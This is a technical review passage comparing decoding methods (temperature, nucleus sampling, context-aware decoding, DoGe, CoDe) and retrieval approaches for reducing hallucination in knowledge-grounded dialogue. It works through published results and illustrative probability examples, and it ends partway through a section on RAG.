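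Word-by-word sampling also creates more chances for error. If each word of a 20-word reply has a 1% chance of introducing something unsupported, about 18% of replies will contain at least one such word.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling compared

Yang and colleagues compared the standard decoding rules on Wizard of Wikipedia, using Llama-2-chat with 7 billion parameters. The prompt contained the sentence that the human wizard had selected and asked for an informative reply of no more than 30 words. GPT-4 judged whether each of 200 replies was factual, and the critic from *FaithDial* estimated the share of replies that were faithful to the passage. These are the results for topics that also appear in the dataset's training data, with distinct-2 multiplied by 100:

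| Decoding rule | Distinct-2 | Factual | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40.3 | 87.0% | 31.5% |
| Beam search with 3 partial replies | 41.9 | 87.5% | 42.8% |
| Nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9 | 44.6 | 81.5% | 25.3% |

Nucleus sampling gave more varied replies than greedy decoding, but fewer of them were factual. The difference was 5.5 percentage points, or 11 replies out of 200, which could be chance. But Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on four test sets with two sizes of Llama 2, and nucleus sampling did worse in all eight cases, by 3.5 to 9.5 points. The fine-tuned GPT-2 model that Das and colleagues examined also hallucinated more often with nucleus sampling than with greedy decoding.

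One of the paper's examples is about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The nucleus-sampled reply contained two false statements, one about how many teams he played for and the other about which team made him famous. Beam search mostly repeated the source passage.

Beam search scored higher than greedy decoding on both distinct-2 and factuality, but its lead in factuality was a single reply, and on unseen topics greedy decoding was one reply ahead. This is therefore weak evidence against the idea that variety reduces accuracy. The difference in faithfulness is much larger and appears in all eight cases. It probably comes from copying. When a model has a source passage, the most probable reply is often a close copy of it, and a more thorough search is more likely to find that reply. Beam search also made the replies closer in meaning to their passages, raising a similarity score from 65.0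 to 74.1 with the 13-billion-parameter model.

Copying can also explain the higher distinct-2 score, because the copied passages use varied words. Li and colleagues found that a wider beam search made replies less varied, but their model had no passage to copy.

Greater variety also did not make the replies more informative. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 3 for how much interesting knowledge they contained. On unseen topics, greedy decoding scored 2.26 and nucleus sampling 1.91. Nucleus sampling was also rated lower for naturalness and coherence. Drawing words at random makes replies differ from one another without adding information from the passage.

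The paper also varied the temperature and the nucleus share *p* and plotted the critic's faithfulness score against two measures of variety. One was distinct-2, and the other was a measure of copying, calculated as the length of the longest sequence of words that the reply and the passage share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reply. With more random settings, replies were more varied and copied less, but the critic classified fewer of them as faithful.

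Yang and colleagues conclude that more variety from random sampling "inevitably" reduces faithfulness. The trend is clear for this model, but the two axes of the copying plot partly measure the same thing. A reply that repeats the passage is both faithful and unoriginal, so settings that reduce copying will tend to lower the faithfulness score even if the model makes no more false claims. The factuality results are better evidence of harm because a reply can pass the factuality test without staying close to the passage.

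### Newer models and long documents

Llama 2 came out in 2023, and later models respond differently to the same settings. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest recent test. Roig had 35 open-weight models, with 1 to 480 billion parameters, answer questions about supplied documents. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required combining facts from several. A third group asked about people or details that were not in the documents, so any specific answer counted as a fabrication.

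Roig used temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. The documents filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, far more than the sentence or paragraph in Wizard of Wikipedia. Temperature 0 had the highest overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware type.

The differences were usually small, with a median gap of about 2 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperature on the shortest documents. Roig later calls this gap temperature 0's accuracy advantage, but the best and worst settings could be any of the temperatures tested, so temperature 0's average advantage must be smaller. A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which varied by 7.9 points, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which varied by 8.8.

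The choice of model mattered far more than temperature. Overall accuracy with the shortest documents ranged from 25% to 97% across models. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air were about equally good at finding facts that were in the documents (90% and 91%). But at its best temperature, the Llama model made up answers to 49.5% of the questions about missing information, compared with 3.4% for the GLM model. Document length could also matter more than temperature. GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature was 7% with the shortest documents and 70% with the longest.

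### Endless loops at temperature 0

Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself endlessly when the input is long. Suppose a model has repeated a phrase several times and assigns a probability of 0.6 to each further repetition. Greedy decoding will repeat the phrase forever, while sampling at temperature 1 has a 0.6% chance of repeating it ten more times.

Roig counted any answer that ran into the maximum length as a loop. The table shows the percentage of such answers for four of the affected models:

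| Model and document length | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. The ratio is large mainly because loops almost disappeared at temperature 1, and the absolute difference is about 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B looped only 7 times as often at temperature 0, but the difference is 12 points, which is a much bigger problem for users.

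Loops were rare with the shortest documents, so they should seldom affect a chatbot that answers from one paragraph. They matter more for an assistant that reads many web pages. Google recommends keeping its Gemini 3 models at temperature 1, partly to avoid loops. *HalluHard* quotes that advice and reports that users cannot set the temperature of the GPT-5 models it tested.

### Do higher temperatures reduce fabrication?

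Roig also reports that higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 configurations, or 53%, and concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. But three of the four settings count as "higher", so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time. Temperature 0 had the lowest rate in 42 configurations, nearly twice the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

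This doesn't prove that temperature 0 reduces fabrication either. Repeated runs at temperature 0 give nearly the same answers, so averaging eight of them removes little of the noise, while averaging eight runs at the other settings removes some of it. A noisier score is more likely to be the best or worst of the four, so temperature 0 could score best up to about half the time without a real advantage. It scored best on fabrication 47% of the time, which is consistent with no effect, and on accuracy 60% of the time, which suggests a small benefit.

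The noise is also large compared with the effect of temperature. When Roig tested one Qwen3 model at temperature 0 on two servers with the same type of chip, its fabrication rates were 24.0% and 21.6%. That gap is about the same size as the change for DeepSeek V3.1 with documents of 128,000 tokens, whose rate rose from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1 on one type of hardware. Settling the question would require the average difference between temperatures for each model, with its uncertainty, instead of a count of wins.

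### Other recent tests

Three other studies from 2026 also found that temperature had little effect on most of the models they tested. The studies' scores measure different things, so the table compares each model only with itself.

| Model and task | Measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, long answers with citations | Hallucination rate | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GLM-4.7, long answers with citations | Hallucination rate | 77.1% | 77.5% |
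| GPT-4.1-nano, rewriting résumés | Errors per résumé | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B, health questions | Similarity to the reference answer | 0.649 | 0.644 |
| Falcon-7B, health questions | Similarity to the reference answer | 0.604 | 0.466 |

The first two rows come from *HalluHard*, which tested models in conversations on difficult subjects. GLM-4.7's average was also almost the same at temperature 0.6. Rates for individual subjects changed by up to about 5 points, but in no consistent direction. The models answered without web search, so the results apply to recalling facts, not reading them from a passage.

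Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, asked GPT-4.1-nano to adapt 25 invented résumés to job advertisements. The number of errors fell slightly as the temperature rose, but the counts varied so much between résumés that this is probably chance. At temperature 0, 55 of the 62 errors were mentions of a cloud-computing provider that the original job description in the résumé did not include. The advertisements often asked for experience with other providers, so the prompt made these errors probable, and a low temperature can't remove errors of that kind.

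The health questions are closest to knowledge-grounded dialogue, since the model had to answer from a supplied text. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) split each answer into simple facts and compared them with the facts in a reference answer and in the source text. The scores for Llama-2, Gemma and Mistral hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 1 on either comparison, but Falcon-7B got much worse. Falcon-7B was a baseline alongside the three instruction-tuned models, and it seems to have been an ordinary pretrained model, which would give it less concentrated probabilities to sample from.

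### Confident errors that survive resampling

Some errors come back even when a model answers the same question many times. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 wrong answers that the assistant versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B had given from memory with a confidence of at least 0.95. They then drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Same wrong answer, Mistral | Same wrong answer, Qwen | Right answer, Mistral | Right answer, Qwen |
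|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Adding a nucleus cut-off of 0.9 at temperature 0.7 changed these figures by less than a point. As the temperature rose, the original error became less common, but a different wrong answer usually replaced it.

The paper sometimes describes the "same wrong answer" figures as a share of the errors and sometimes as a share of the new samples. The first is more plausible. A four-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 per token has a joint probability of about 0.81, so sampling at temperature 1 should reproduce it about four times in five. A rate of 44% makes sense only if it counts errors that recurred in all or nearly all of the ten samples. If so, the errors are even more persistent than the figures suggest.

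This persistence also undermines a common check for hallucinations, which is to ask the same question several times and distrust an answer that keeps changing. A measure of disagreement between samples scored 0.78 at distinguishing right from wrong answers for base models but only 0.51 for assistants, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Huang and colleagues had a Llama 3 assistant answer repeatedly and withhold answers without enough agreement, but this removed only 6.8% of its confident errors.

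### Why the older and newer results differ

Lowering the temperature can substantially reduce errors only if the model spreads its probability over several answers and the right answer is the most likely one. Models spread their probability this way less often after post-training. Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the first word of each answer, which is high when probability is spread over many words, in the Llama model whose developers released every training stage. The entropy fell from 3.63 in the base model to 2.82 after instruction tuning, 2.15 after preference training and 1.94 after reinforcement learning.

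Temperature matters less when a model concentrates its probability on one answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and always gives its leading answer a probability of 0.98. The leading answer is right for 50 questions, and for the other 50 the right answer has the remaining 0.02. At temperature 1, the model would average one error on the first 50 questions and 49 on the rest, for a total of 50. Greedy decoding also makes 50 errors, all on the second group. If the leading answer is right for 90 of the 100 questions, temperature 1 gives an average of 11.6 errors and greedy decoding gives 10.

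This fits the recent results quite well. Temperature had no visible effect on *HalluHard*'s difficult questions, where the leading answer is often wrong. Temperature 0 probably had a small advantage on Roig's document questions, which the better models mostly answered correctly.

It doesn't fully explain the older results, though, because Llama-2-chat had also been through instruction tuning and preference training. Arumugam and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter version that lost factuality under nucleus sampling in Yang and colleagues' study, and its scores barely changed. This may be partly because Arumugam and colleagues scored replies by how similar their facts were in meaning to those in the reference answer. One wrong date in an otherwise good answer might hardly lower that score, while GPT-4 could mark the whole reply as false.

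The effect of temperature probably also depends on the task. A question about a document usually has one right answer, which the document makes much more probable than any other. A chat reply can go in many directions, and a single unlikely word can begin a claim that the model then has to complete. For example, almost any team name is grammatical after "He played for". Newer assistants may therefore still lose some accuracy at high temperatures in open-ended conversation, even though they lose little on document questions. One way to test this would be to run a current model on Wizard of Wikipedia with greedy decoding and with sampling, and have the same judge check both sets of replies.

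Concentrated probabilities also limit how much a higher temperature can increase variety. If one metaphor for time has a probability of 0.98, sampling at temperature 1 will produce it 98% of the time. This probably helps explain why the assistants in *Artificial Hivemind* gave such similar answers even when sampled 50 times each. A much higher temperature would produce other answers, but it would also make unsuitable words more likely.

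A single temperature also applies to every word of a reply, although some words have many more acceptable alternatives than others. In "He was born in 1977, and he's the best there is", the passage determines the year, but the rest of the sentence could be worded in many ways. In the worked examples, temperature 1 gives the wrong year 40% of the time, and temperature 0.5 gives the bland reply 53% of the time. Temperature 0.7 still gives 10% wrong years and 23% bland replies. To do better on both, a decoding method would have to treat the year differently from the words around it.

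## Decoding methods that aim for both variety and accuracy

Since 2022, researchers have developed decoding methods that treat words within a reply differently. Some adjust how random each word choice is or how much the passage affects it, and others compare several complete replies. None requires retraining the model.

### Less randomness late in a sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that random word choices do more harm late in a sentence than early. One of their models invented the claim "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". The first four words, "Samuel Witwer's father is", contain nothing false, but few endings would make the sentence true.

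Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as a sentence proceeds. For the *t*-th token of a sentence, the nucleus share is

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where *p* is the starting share, λ is a decay factor and ω is a floor. With *p* = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the share falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 after each full stop.

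When the share is 0.3 and the most likely word has a probability of at least 0.3, that word fills the nucleus by itself and the model has to choose it. In the earlier example, where the right birth year has a probability of 0.6, the model would always get the year right, while the opening of the reply could still vary. But if a wrong year were the most likely, at 0.5, the model would always choose that year.

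Lee and colleagues tested the method on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that continued a given sentence without a source passage. They measured errors as the share of names and other entities in the generated text that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Decoding rule | Entity errors | Distinct-4 | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus at *p* = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
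| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Lowering *p* throughout the text also reduces errors, so a fair test compares the method with ordinary nucleus sampling at lower values of *p*. Lee and colleagues did this and found that their method made fewer errors at the same level of variety. However, a word's position in the sentence only roughly predicts whether it states a fact. In "Born in 1977, Henry is the best there is", the nucleus is still large when the model generates the year and has shrunk by the time it reaches the harmless opinion.

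### Strengthening the words the passage supports

Context-aware decoding looks at the passage instead of the word's position. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it for cases where a model ignores its source. For each word, the method works as follows:

1. The model predicts the next word from the conversation and the passage, which gives the probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>*.
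2. It predicts the same word again from the conversation alone, which gives *p<sub>c</sub>*.
3. The method raises the probability of words that the passage made more likely and lowers the rest:

$$p(y_t) \propto p_k(y_t)\left(\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_c(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

4. An ordinary decoding rule picks a word from the new probabilities, and both predictions continue from it.

The ratio resembles mutual-information scoring, but it measures how much the passage raises a word's probability, not how much the other speaker's message does. In one example, LLaMA was given a passage saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. Suppose "Two" has a probability of 0.5 with the passage and 0.8 without it, "Three" has 0.4 and 0.1, and all other words together have 0.1 either way. With α at 1, "Three" rises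 to about 79% and "Two" falls to 16%.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on questions whose documents they had altered to give a different answer. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. An instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 model improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy with unaltered documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this fall to FLAN-T5's training, which included the same questions.

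A later test suggests a more general cause. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, ran context-aware decoding on six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It scored 7.8 points higher than ordinary sampling on passages that contradicted the model's memory, but 2.1 points lower on passages that agreed with it. If a model already knows the answer, the passage hardly raises that answer's probability, so the method favours some other word in the passage. For example, a model was asked who played a character, and the passage listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model answered correctly with ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

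Lee, Park and Lim's own method compares the full prompt with two altered ones. One tells the model to ignore the passage, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. If ℓ is a word's log-probability under the full prompt, and ℓ<sub>D</sub> and ℓ<sub>E</sub> are its log-probabilities under the two altered prompts, the word's new score is

$$s = \ell + 1.0\,(\ell - \ell_D) + 0.5\,(\ell - \ell_E)$$

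The changed instruction mainly affects predictions when the passage and the model's memory disagree, so the method can give that instruction more weight without much harm to other predictions. The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. Lee, Park and Lim tested only short answers, so the results don't show whether the method makes chat replies more or less natural.

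### Drawing several replies and keeping the surest

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, leave the word probabilities alone and choose between complete replies. The model draws five replies to the same message, a program scores each one, and the other speaker sees only the winner. There are two ways to score a reply:

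- The first is the average log-probability of its words.
- The second is agreement. An entailment classifier estimates how far the reply and each of the other candidates support each other, and the program adds up the results.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 117 million to 3 billion parameters on FaithDial. The table shows the share of the smallest model's replies, generated with nucleus sampling, that the critic from *FaithDial* accepted as faithful.

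| Test data | One reply | Best of five by probability | Best of five by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 91.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| CMU-DoG | 38.3% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Topical-Chat | 14.6% | 16.7% | 15.1% |

Ranking did not always help. With a T5 model on Topical-Chat, choosing replies by probability reduced the share of faithful replies from 26.4% to 23.8%. Certainty correlated only weakly with hallucination, between −0.17 and −0.27 when measured by probability and between −0.07 and −0.17 when measured by agreement. The critic and the models were both trained on FaithDial's corrected replies, so the critic's scores probably overstate the improvement.

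A bigger concern is that Wan and colleagues did not measure variety or whether the replies answered the other speaker. In the earlier example, a bland reply has a probability of 10% and each of 90 informative replies has 1%. If the replies are equally long, ranking by probability picks the bland one whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 41% of the time with five candidates and 88% with 20. The method may therefore bring back the blandness that sampling was meant to avoid.

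### Hiding the passage when the model is confident

DoGe tries to improve variety and accuracy together by deciding, word by word, whether the model needs its passage. Yang and colleagues reason that a constantly visible passage tempts the model to copy it, and that a model which is confident without the passage can safely use its own words. They calculate confidence as

$$F = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H + 1}} - \gamma$$

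where *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the leading word, *H* is the entropy of the prediction in bits and γ is a preset threshold. If two years have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the square root is 0.78. If ten years have 0.1 each, it is 0.15. For each word, DoGe then takes these steps:

1. It predicts the word with and without the passage and calculates the confidence of both predictions.
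2. If the confidence without the passage is above the threshold, or if the passage makes the model less confident, DoGe hides the passage and draws a word by nucleus sampling at 0.9.
3. Otherwise, it takes the four most probable words given the passage and ranks them again. A word gains points if the model attends strongly to the passage when producing it, or if it makes the reply closer in meaning to the passage. It loses points for resembling earlier words. DoGe then takes the word with the highest score.

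The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat on FaithDial. As in the earlier comparison of standard decoding rules, the critic judged faithfulness and GPT-4 checked 200 replies for factuality.

| Method | Distinct-2 (×100) | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.0 | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Beam search | 40.0 | 46.2% | 89.5% |
| Nucleus at *p* = 0.9 | 43.5 | 29.2% | 79.5% |
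| Factual-nucleus | 42.3 | 31.3% | 83.0% |
| DoGe | 47.5 | 48.0% | 91.0% |
| DoGe, passage always visible | 43.4 | 47.7% | 90.5% |
| DoGe, without the new ranking | 42.9 | 35.1% | 89.0% |

DoGe leads beam search in factuality by only three replies, but it leads nucleus sampling by 23. It therefore avoided the loss of accuracy that usually comes with more varied sampling. The last two rows suggest that hiding the passage mainly adds variety, while the new ranking adds most of the faithfulness. Distinct-2 was 43.7 without the penalty for resembling earlier words, so the penalty added about as much variety as hiding the passage did.

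On Wizard of Wikipedia topics that also appear in the training data, DoGe's distinct-2 score of 49.6 was almost eight points higher than beam search's, but its share of faithful replies, 43.9%, was only about one point higher. The two methods tied on factuality. On Holl-E, a dataset of conversations about films, beam search was more faithful than DoGe (39.9% against 37.4%).

### Blending two predictions

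CoDe, short for Collaborative Decoding, replaces DoGe's switch with a gradual blend. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, combine the predictions with and without the passage as

$$p(y_t) \propto p_k(y_t)^{\alpha}\; p_c(y_t)^{1-\alpha}$$

When α is 1, this formula gives ordinary decoding with the passage, and when α is 0, the passage has no effect. Context-aware decoding at full strength corresponds to an α of 2. CoDe keeps α between 0 and 1, so its blend gives the passage less influence than ordinary decoding.

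CoDe recalculates α for every word:

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta\, C_k}{C_c + \delta\, C_k}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H}}, \qquad \delta = 3\,e^{\text{JSD}}$$

*C<sub>k</sub>* and *C<sub>c</sub>* are the model's confidence with and without the passage. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. CoDe also adds a tiny constant to *H* to avoid dividing by zero. The passage gets more weight when it makes the model confident and when it changes the prediction a lot.

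Suppose the model must choose the first word of its reply to the Henry fan from only three options. "Thierry" would begin a copy of the passage, while "He" and "Great" would begin a more conversational reply.

| First word | With the passage | Without it | Context-aware, α = 1 | CoDe's blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierry | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| He | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Great | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

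The entropies are 1.46 bits with the passage and 1.19 without it, which gives confidences of 0.56 and 0.71. The divergence is 0.18 bits, so δ is 3.58 and α is 0.74. For "He", the blend is 0.40<sup>0.74</sup> × 0.60<sup>0.26</sup>, or 0.45, and dividing by the total for all three words gives 0.50. Ordinary greedy decoding would start copying, and context-aware decoding would almost certainly do the same, but CoDe's blend makes "He" the most likely word.

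CoDe then reranks the four most probable words to keep the reply tied to the passage. Each word's final score is a weighted sum of its blended probability (weight 0.4), its similarity to the closest word in the passage (0.3), and the strongest attention between it and the passage (0.3). CoDe picks the word with the highest score, so it doesn't use random sampling.

### What CoDe gains

Yang, Si and Lin compared CoDe with ten other methods. These are the main results for FaithDial with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat:

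| Method | Diversity | Coherence | Creativity | Judged faithful | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 86.9 | 28.5 |
| Nucleus | 35.6 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 79.7 | 23.4 |
| Factual-nucleus | 34.1 | 57.3 | 32.9 | 82.0 | 24.3 |
| Context-aware | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 90.4 | 32.1 |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 90.8 | 32.4 |

Diversity combines distinct-1 to distinct-4, and coherence measures how similar the reply's meaning is to the conversation's. "Judged faithful" is the percentage of replies that a specially trained language-model judge accepted. The critic's scores are far lower, probably because it counts personal remarks as hallucinations, but these five methods rank in the same order on both measures.

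CoDe matched nucleus sampling on diversity and was slightly more faithful than context-aware decoding, which had the least varied replies of the five methods. It was only marginally more coherent than greedy decoding, and it did not improve creativity. The creativity score falls when a reply takes long runs of words from the passage. If half of a ten-word reply comes from the passage, it scores 0.71 when the five words are scattered and 0.32 when they form one run (the table multiplies these scores by 100). So CoDe's replies were more varied than greedy ones, but by this measure they reused the passage in much the same way.

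Five people who compared 200 replies were somewhat more positive. They preferred CoDe for creativity 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding and 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding. They also found it more natural than greedy decoding and nucleus sampling.

When the new ranking was removed from CoDe, 85.5% of the replies passed the judge and creativity rose to 33.9. The blend alone therefore gave about the same diversity and creativity as nucleus sampling, with nearly six points more faithfulness. Adding the ranking raised faithfulness by about five points and lowered creativity by four. This looks like a better trade-off between faithfulness and creativity, although the paper's title refers to breaking the trade-off.

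One sample reply shows how a friendlier style can introduce a new claim. A speaker mentioned volunteering at a nursing home, and the passage described short stays for people who may need physical, occupational or speech therapy. Context-aware decoding mostly copied the passage. CoDe wrote, "You can assist those who need physical, occupational, or speech therapy during their recovery." This answer is more natural, but nothing in the passage supports its claim that volunteers can help these patients.

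Yang, Si and Lin also tested five other models, including newer ones, with up to 14 billion parameters. CoDe beat greedy decoding on both diversity and judged faithfulness with all five, but by smaller margins. For the Qwen 2.5 models, the gain in judged faithfulness shrank from 2.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 1.6 at 7 billion and 0.7 at 14 billion. Larger models already stay close to the passage with greedy decoding, so CoDe has less to correct.

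The evidence for DoGe and CoDe in conversation comes from the teams that developed them, which share members, and the CoDe paper does not compare the two methods. Three papers from 2026 propose broadly similar methods, but none compares its method with DoGe or CoDe.

### When the model is confident and wrong

DoGe and CoDe both treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, which is risky for assistants because they make many more confident errors than base models. If a model without its passage assigns high probability to the wrong birth year for Henry, say 1931, DoGe hides the passage that could correct the error.

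The second half of DoGe's rule can cause the same problem. When a passage contradicts the model's memory, the model may split its probability between the two years and become less confident. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop in confidence as a sign that the passage is irrelevant, so DoGe hides the passage.

CoDe's blend can also turn a right answer into a wrong one:

| Year | With the passage | Without it | Context-aware, α = 1 | CoDe's blend |
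|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 1931 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.06 |

Greedy decoding with the passage would give the correct year here. CoDe's new ranking could still put 1977 first, since the passage contains it, but 1977's combined similarity and attention would have to exceed 1931's by 0.8 out of a possible 2. Yang, Si and Lin found that CoDe did slightly worse than context-aware decoding on questions with altered documents (31.6% against 31.9%), though both did better than greedy decoding (26.3%).

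*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses a stricter switch. It ignores the passage only if the model is confident without it and the passage hardly changes the prediction. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage, unless the top two words are almost tied, in which case it blends the two predictions with a form of context-aware decoding. Blending produced only 1% to 2% of the tokens, so choosing between the predictions mattered much more.

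The stricter switch protects against the opposite error, in which a misleading passage changes a correct answer to a wrong one. A model correctly answered from memory that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979. A passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978 changed the answer to 1978 under ordinary decoding and three context-aware methods, but not under Tao and Agrawal's method.

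The method's overall results are less impressive than this example. On 100 questions with misleading passages, it scored 31%, compared with 29% for ordinary decoding with the passage. Lee, Park and Lim tested it independently and also found it only about 0.2 points better than ordinary sampling on average, although Tao and Agrawal designed it for greedy decoding. Its gains are larger over other context-aware methods, which are more affected by misleading passages.

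### Cost and access

Most of these methods need the model's probabilities for every word, which companies often don't provide. Tao and Agrawal found that misleading passages also made GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 perform worse, but they could not apply their method to either model. Even with an open model, a developer may have to change the software that runs it. *Grounded Decoding* (2026), which also combines two predictions, used a modified version of the vLLM serving software.

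Comparing predictions with and without the passage means running the model twice for every word, though the delay can be modest when both runs happen in parallel. DoGe took 1.61 seconds per reply, compared with 1.02 for greedy decoding and 1.58 for beam search. Wan and colleagues' ranking requires five complete replies, and the agreement score also requires comparing every pair, which means ten comparisons for five replies and 190 for 20.

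Of these methods, only ranking by agreement works without word probabilities, because its classifier needs just the text of the replies. But agreement is weak evidence that an assistant's reply is accurate, because assistants often repeat the same wrong answer.

Developers who can change only the prompt can still tell the model to follow the passage even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. In Lee, Park and Lim's tests, this instruction alone raised scores by 3.4 points on one set of such passages and 1.2 on another. Adding their decoding method raised them by a further 6.5 and 7.3 points.

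## Retrieving better sources

Decoding methods change how a model uses its source passage, but they can't supply facts missing from it. In many tests, a person has already chosen a suitable passage, but an assistant in ordinary use has to find its own. A poor choice can leave it with nothing accurate to add.

### Searching from a conversation

Shuster and colleagues compared several retrieval systems in the study that produced the Thierry Henry replies. Most of the systems searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, as follows:

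1. Before any conversation starts, a neural network converts every passage into a vector that represents its content.
2. At each turn, a second network converts the conversation so far into a vector of the same length. This is the query.
3. The system scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.
4. It returns the passages with the highest scores, usually five, and converts the scores into probabilities.

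A conversation makes a worse query than a single question. "When was Thierry Henry born?" includes the person and the missing fact, but "What about you?" includes neither. The earlier turns do mention Henry, but in a long chat they may also mention topics the speakers have left behind. The reply also doesn't depend on one particular fact, because the speaker only wants to hear something interesting about Henry.

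Shuster and colleagues tried searching with only the latest turn, to avoid old topics. Knowledge F1, which measures the reply's overlap with the passage that the human speaker used, fell from 26.0 to 22.3 in one system and from 27.9 to 23.3 in another. Losing the earlier context therefore hurt more than removing old topics helped.

The query network had been trained on question-answering data and transferred badly to conversation. On familiar topics, its top-ranked passage contained the wizard's chosen sentence in only 5.8% of turns. Fine-tuning it together with the dialogue model raised this to 28.1%. The fine-tuning needs no labels for the right passage. If one passage makes the human's reply more probable than another does, the loss raises that passage's score for the conversation. The 21 million passage vectors stay fixed, so they don't need to be recomputed.

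Even after fine-tuning, the wizard's sentence appeared among the top five passages in only 36.8% of turns on familiar topics and 33.7% on new ones. A second ranking step, which compared the conversation with each shortlisted passage in more detail, raised these figures by less than a percentage point. Another variant drafted a reply and searched again using the draft, but this barely changed Knowledge F1.

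These figures make the search look worse than it is, because many passages could support a good reply. A wizard might answer the Henry fan with a fact about his coaching, while the system finds one about his goals. It matters more that the model can write something accurate from the passages it gets.

### Combining several passages

With five passages, the model has five possible sources for each word. RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, handles this in two ways. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of a complete reply with each passage separately and then takes a weighted average:

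$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} p(k \mid x) \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})$$

Here *p*(*k* | *x*) is the probability that the search assigns to passage *k*, given the conversation *x*. RAG-Token takes the average again at every word:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \sum_{k} p(k \mid x)\, p(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the search has a 0.6 probability of returning a passage about Henry, born in 1977, and a 0.4 probability of returning one about his teammate Zinedine Zidane, born in 1972. The reply has the form "[name] was born in [year]", and the model always takes the name and year from whichever passage it has.

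| Reply | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| Henry, 1977 | 60% | 36% |
| Zidane, 1972 | 40% | 16% |
| Henry, 1972 | 0% | 24% |
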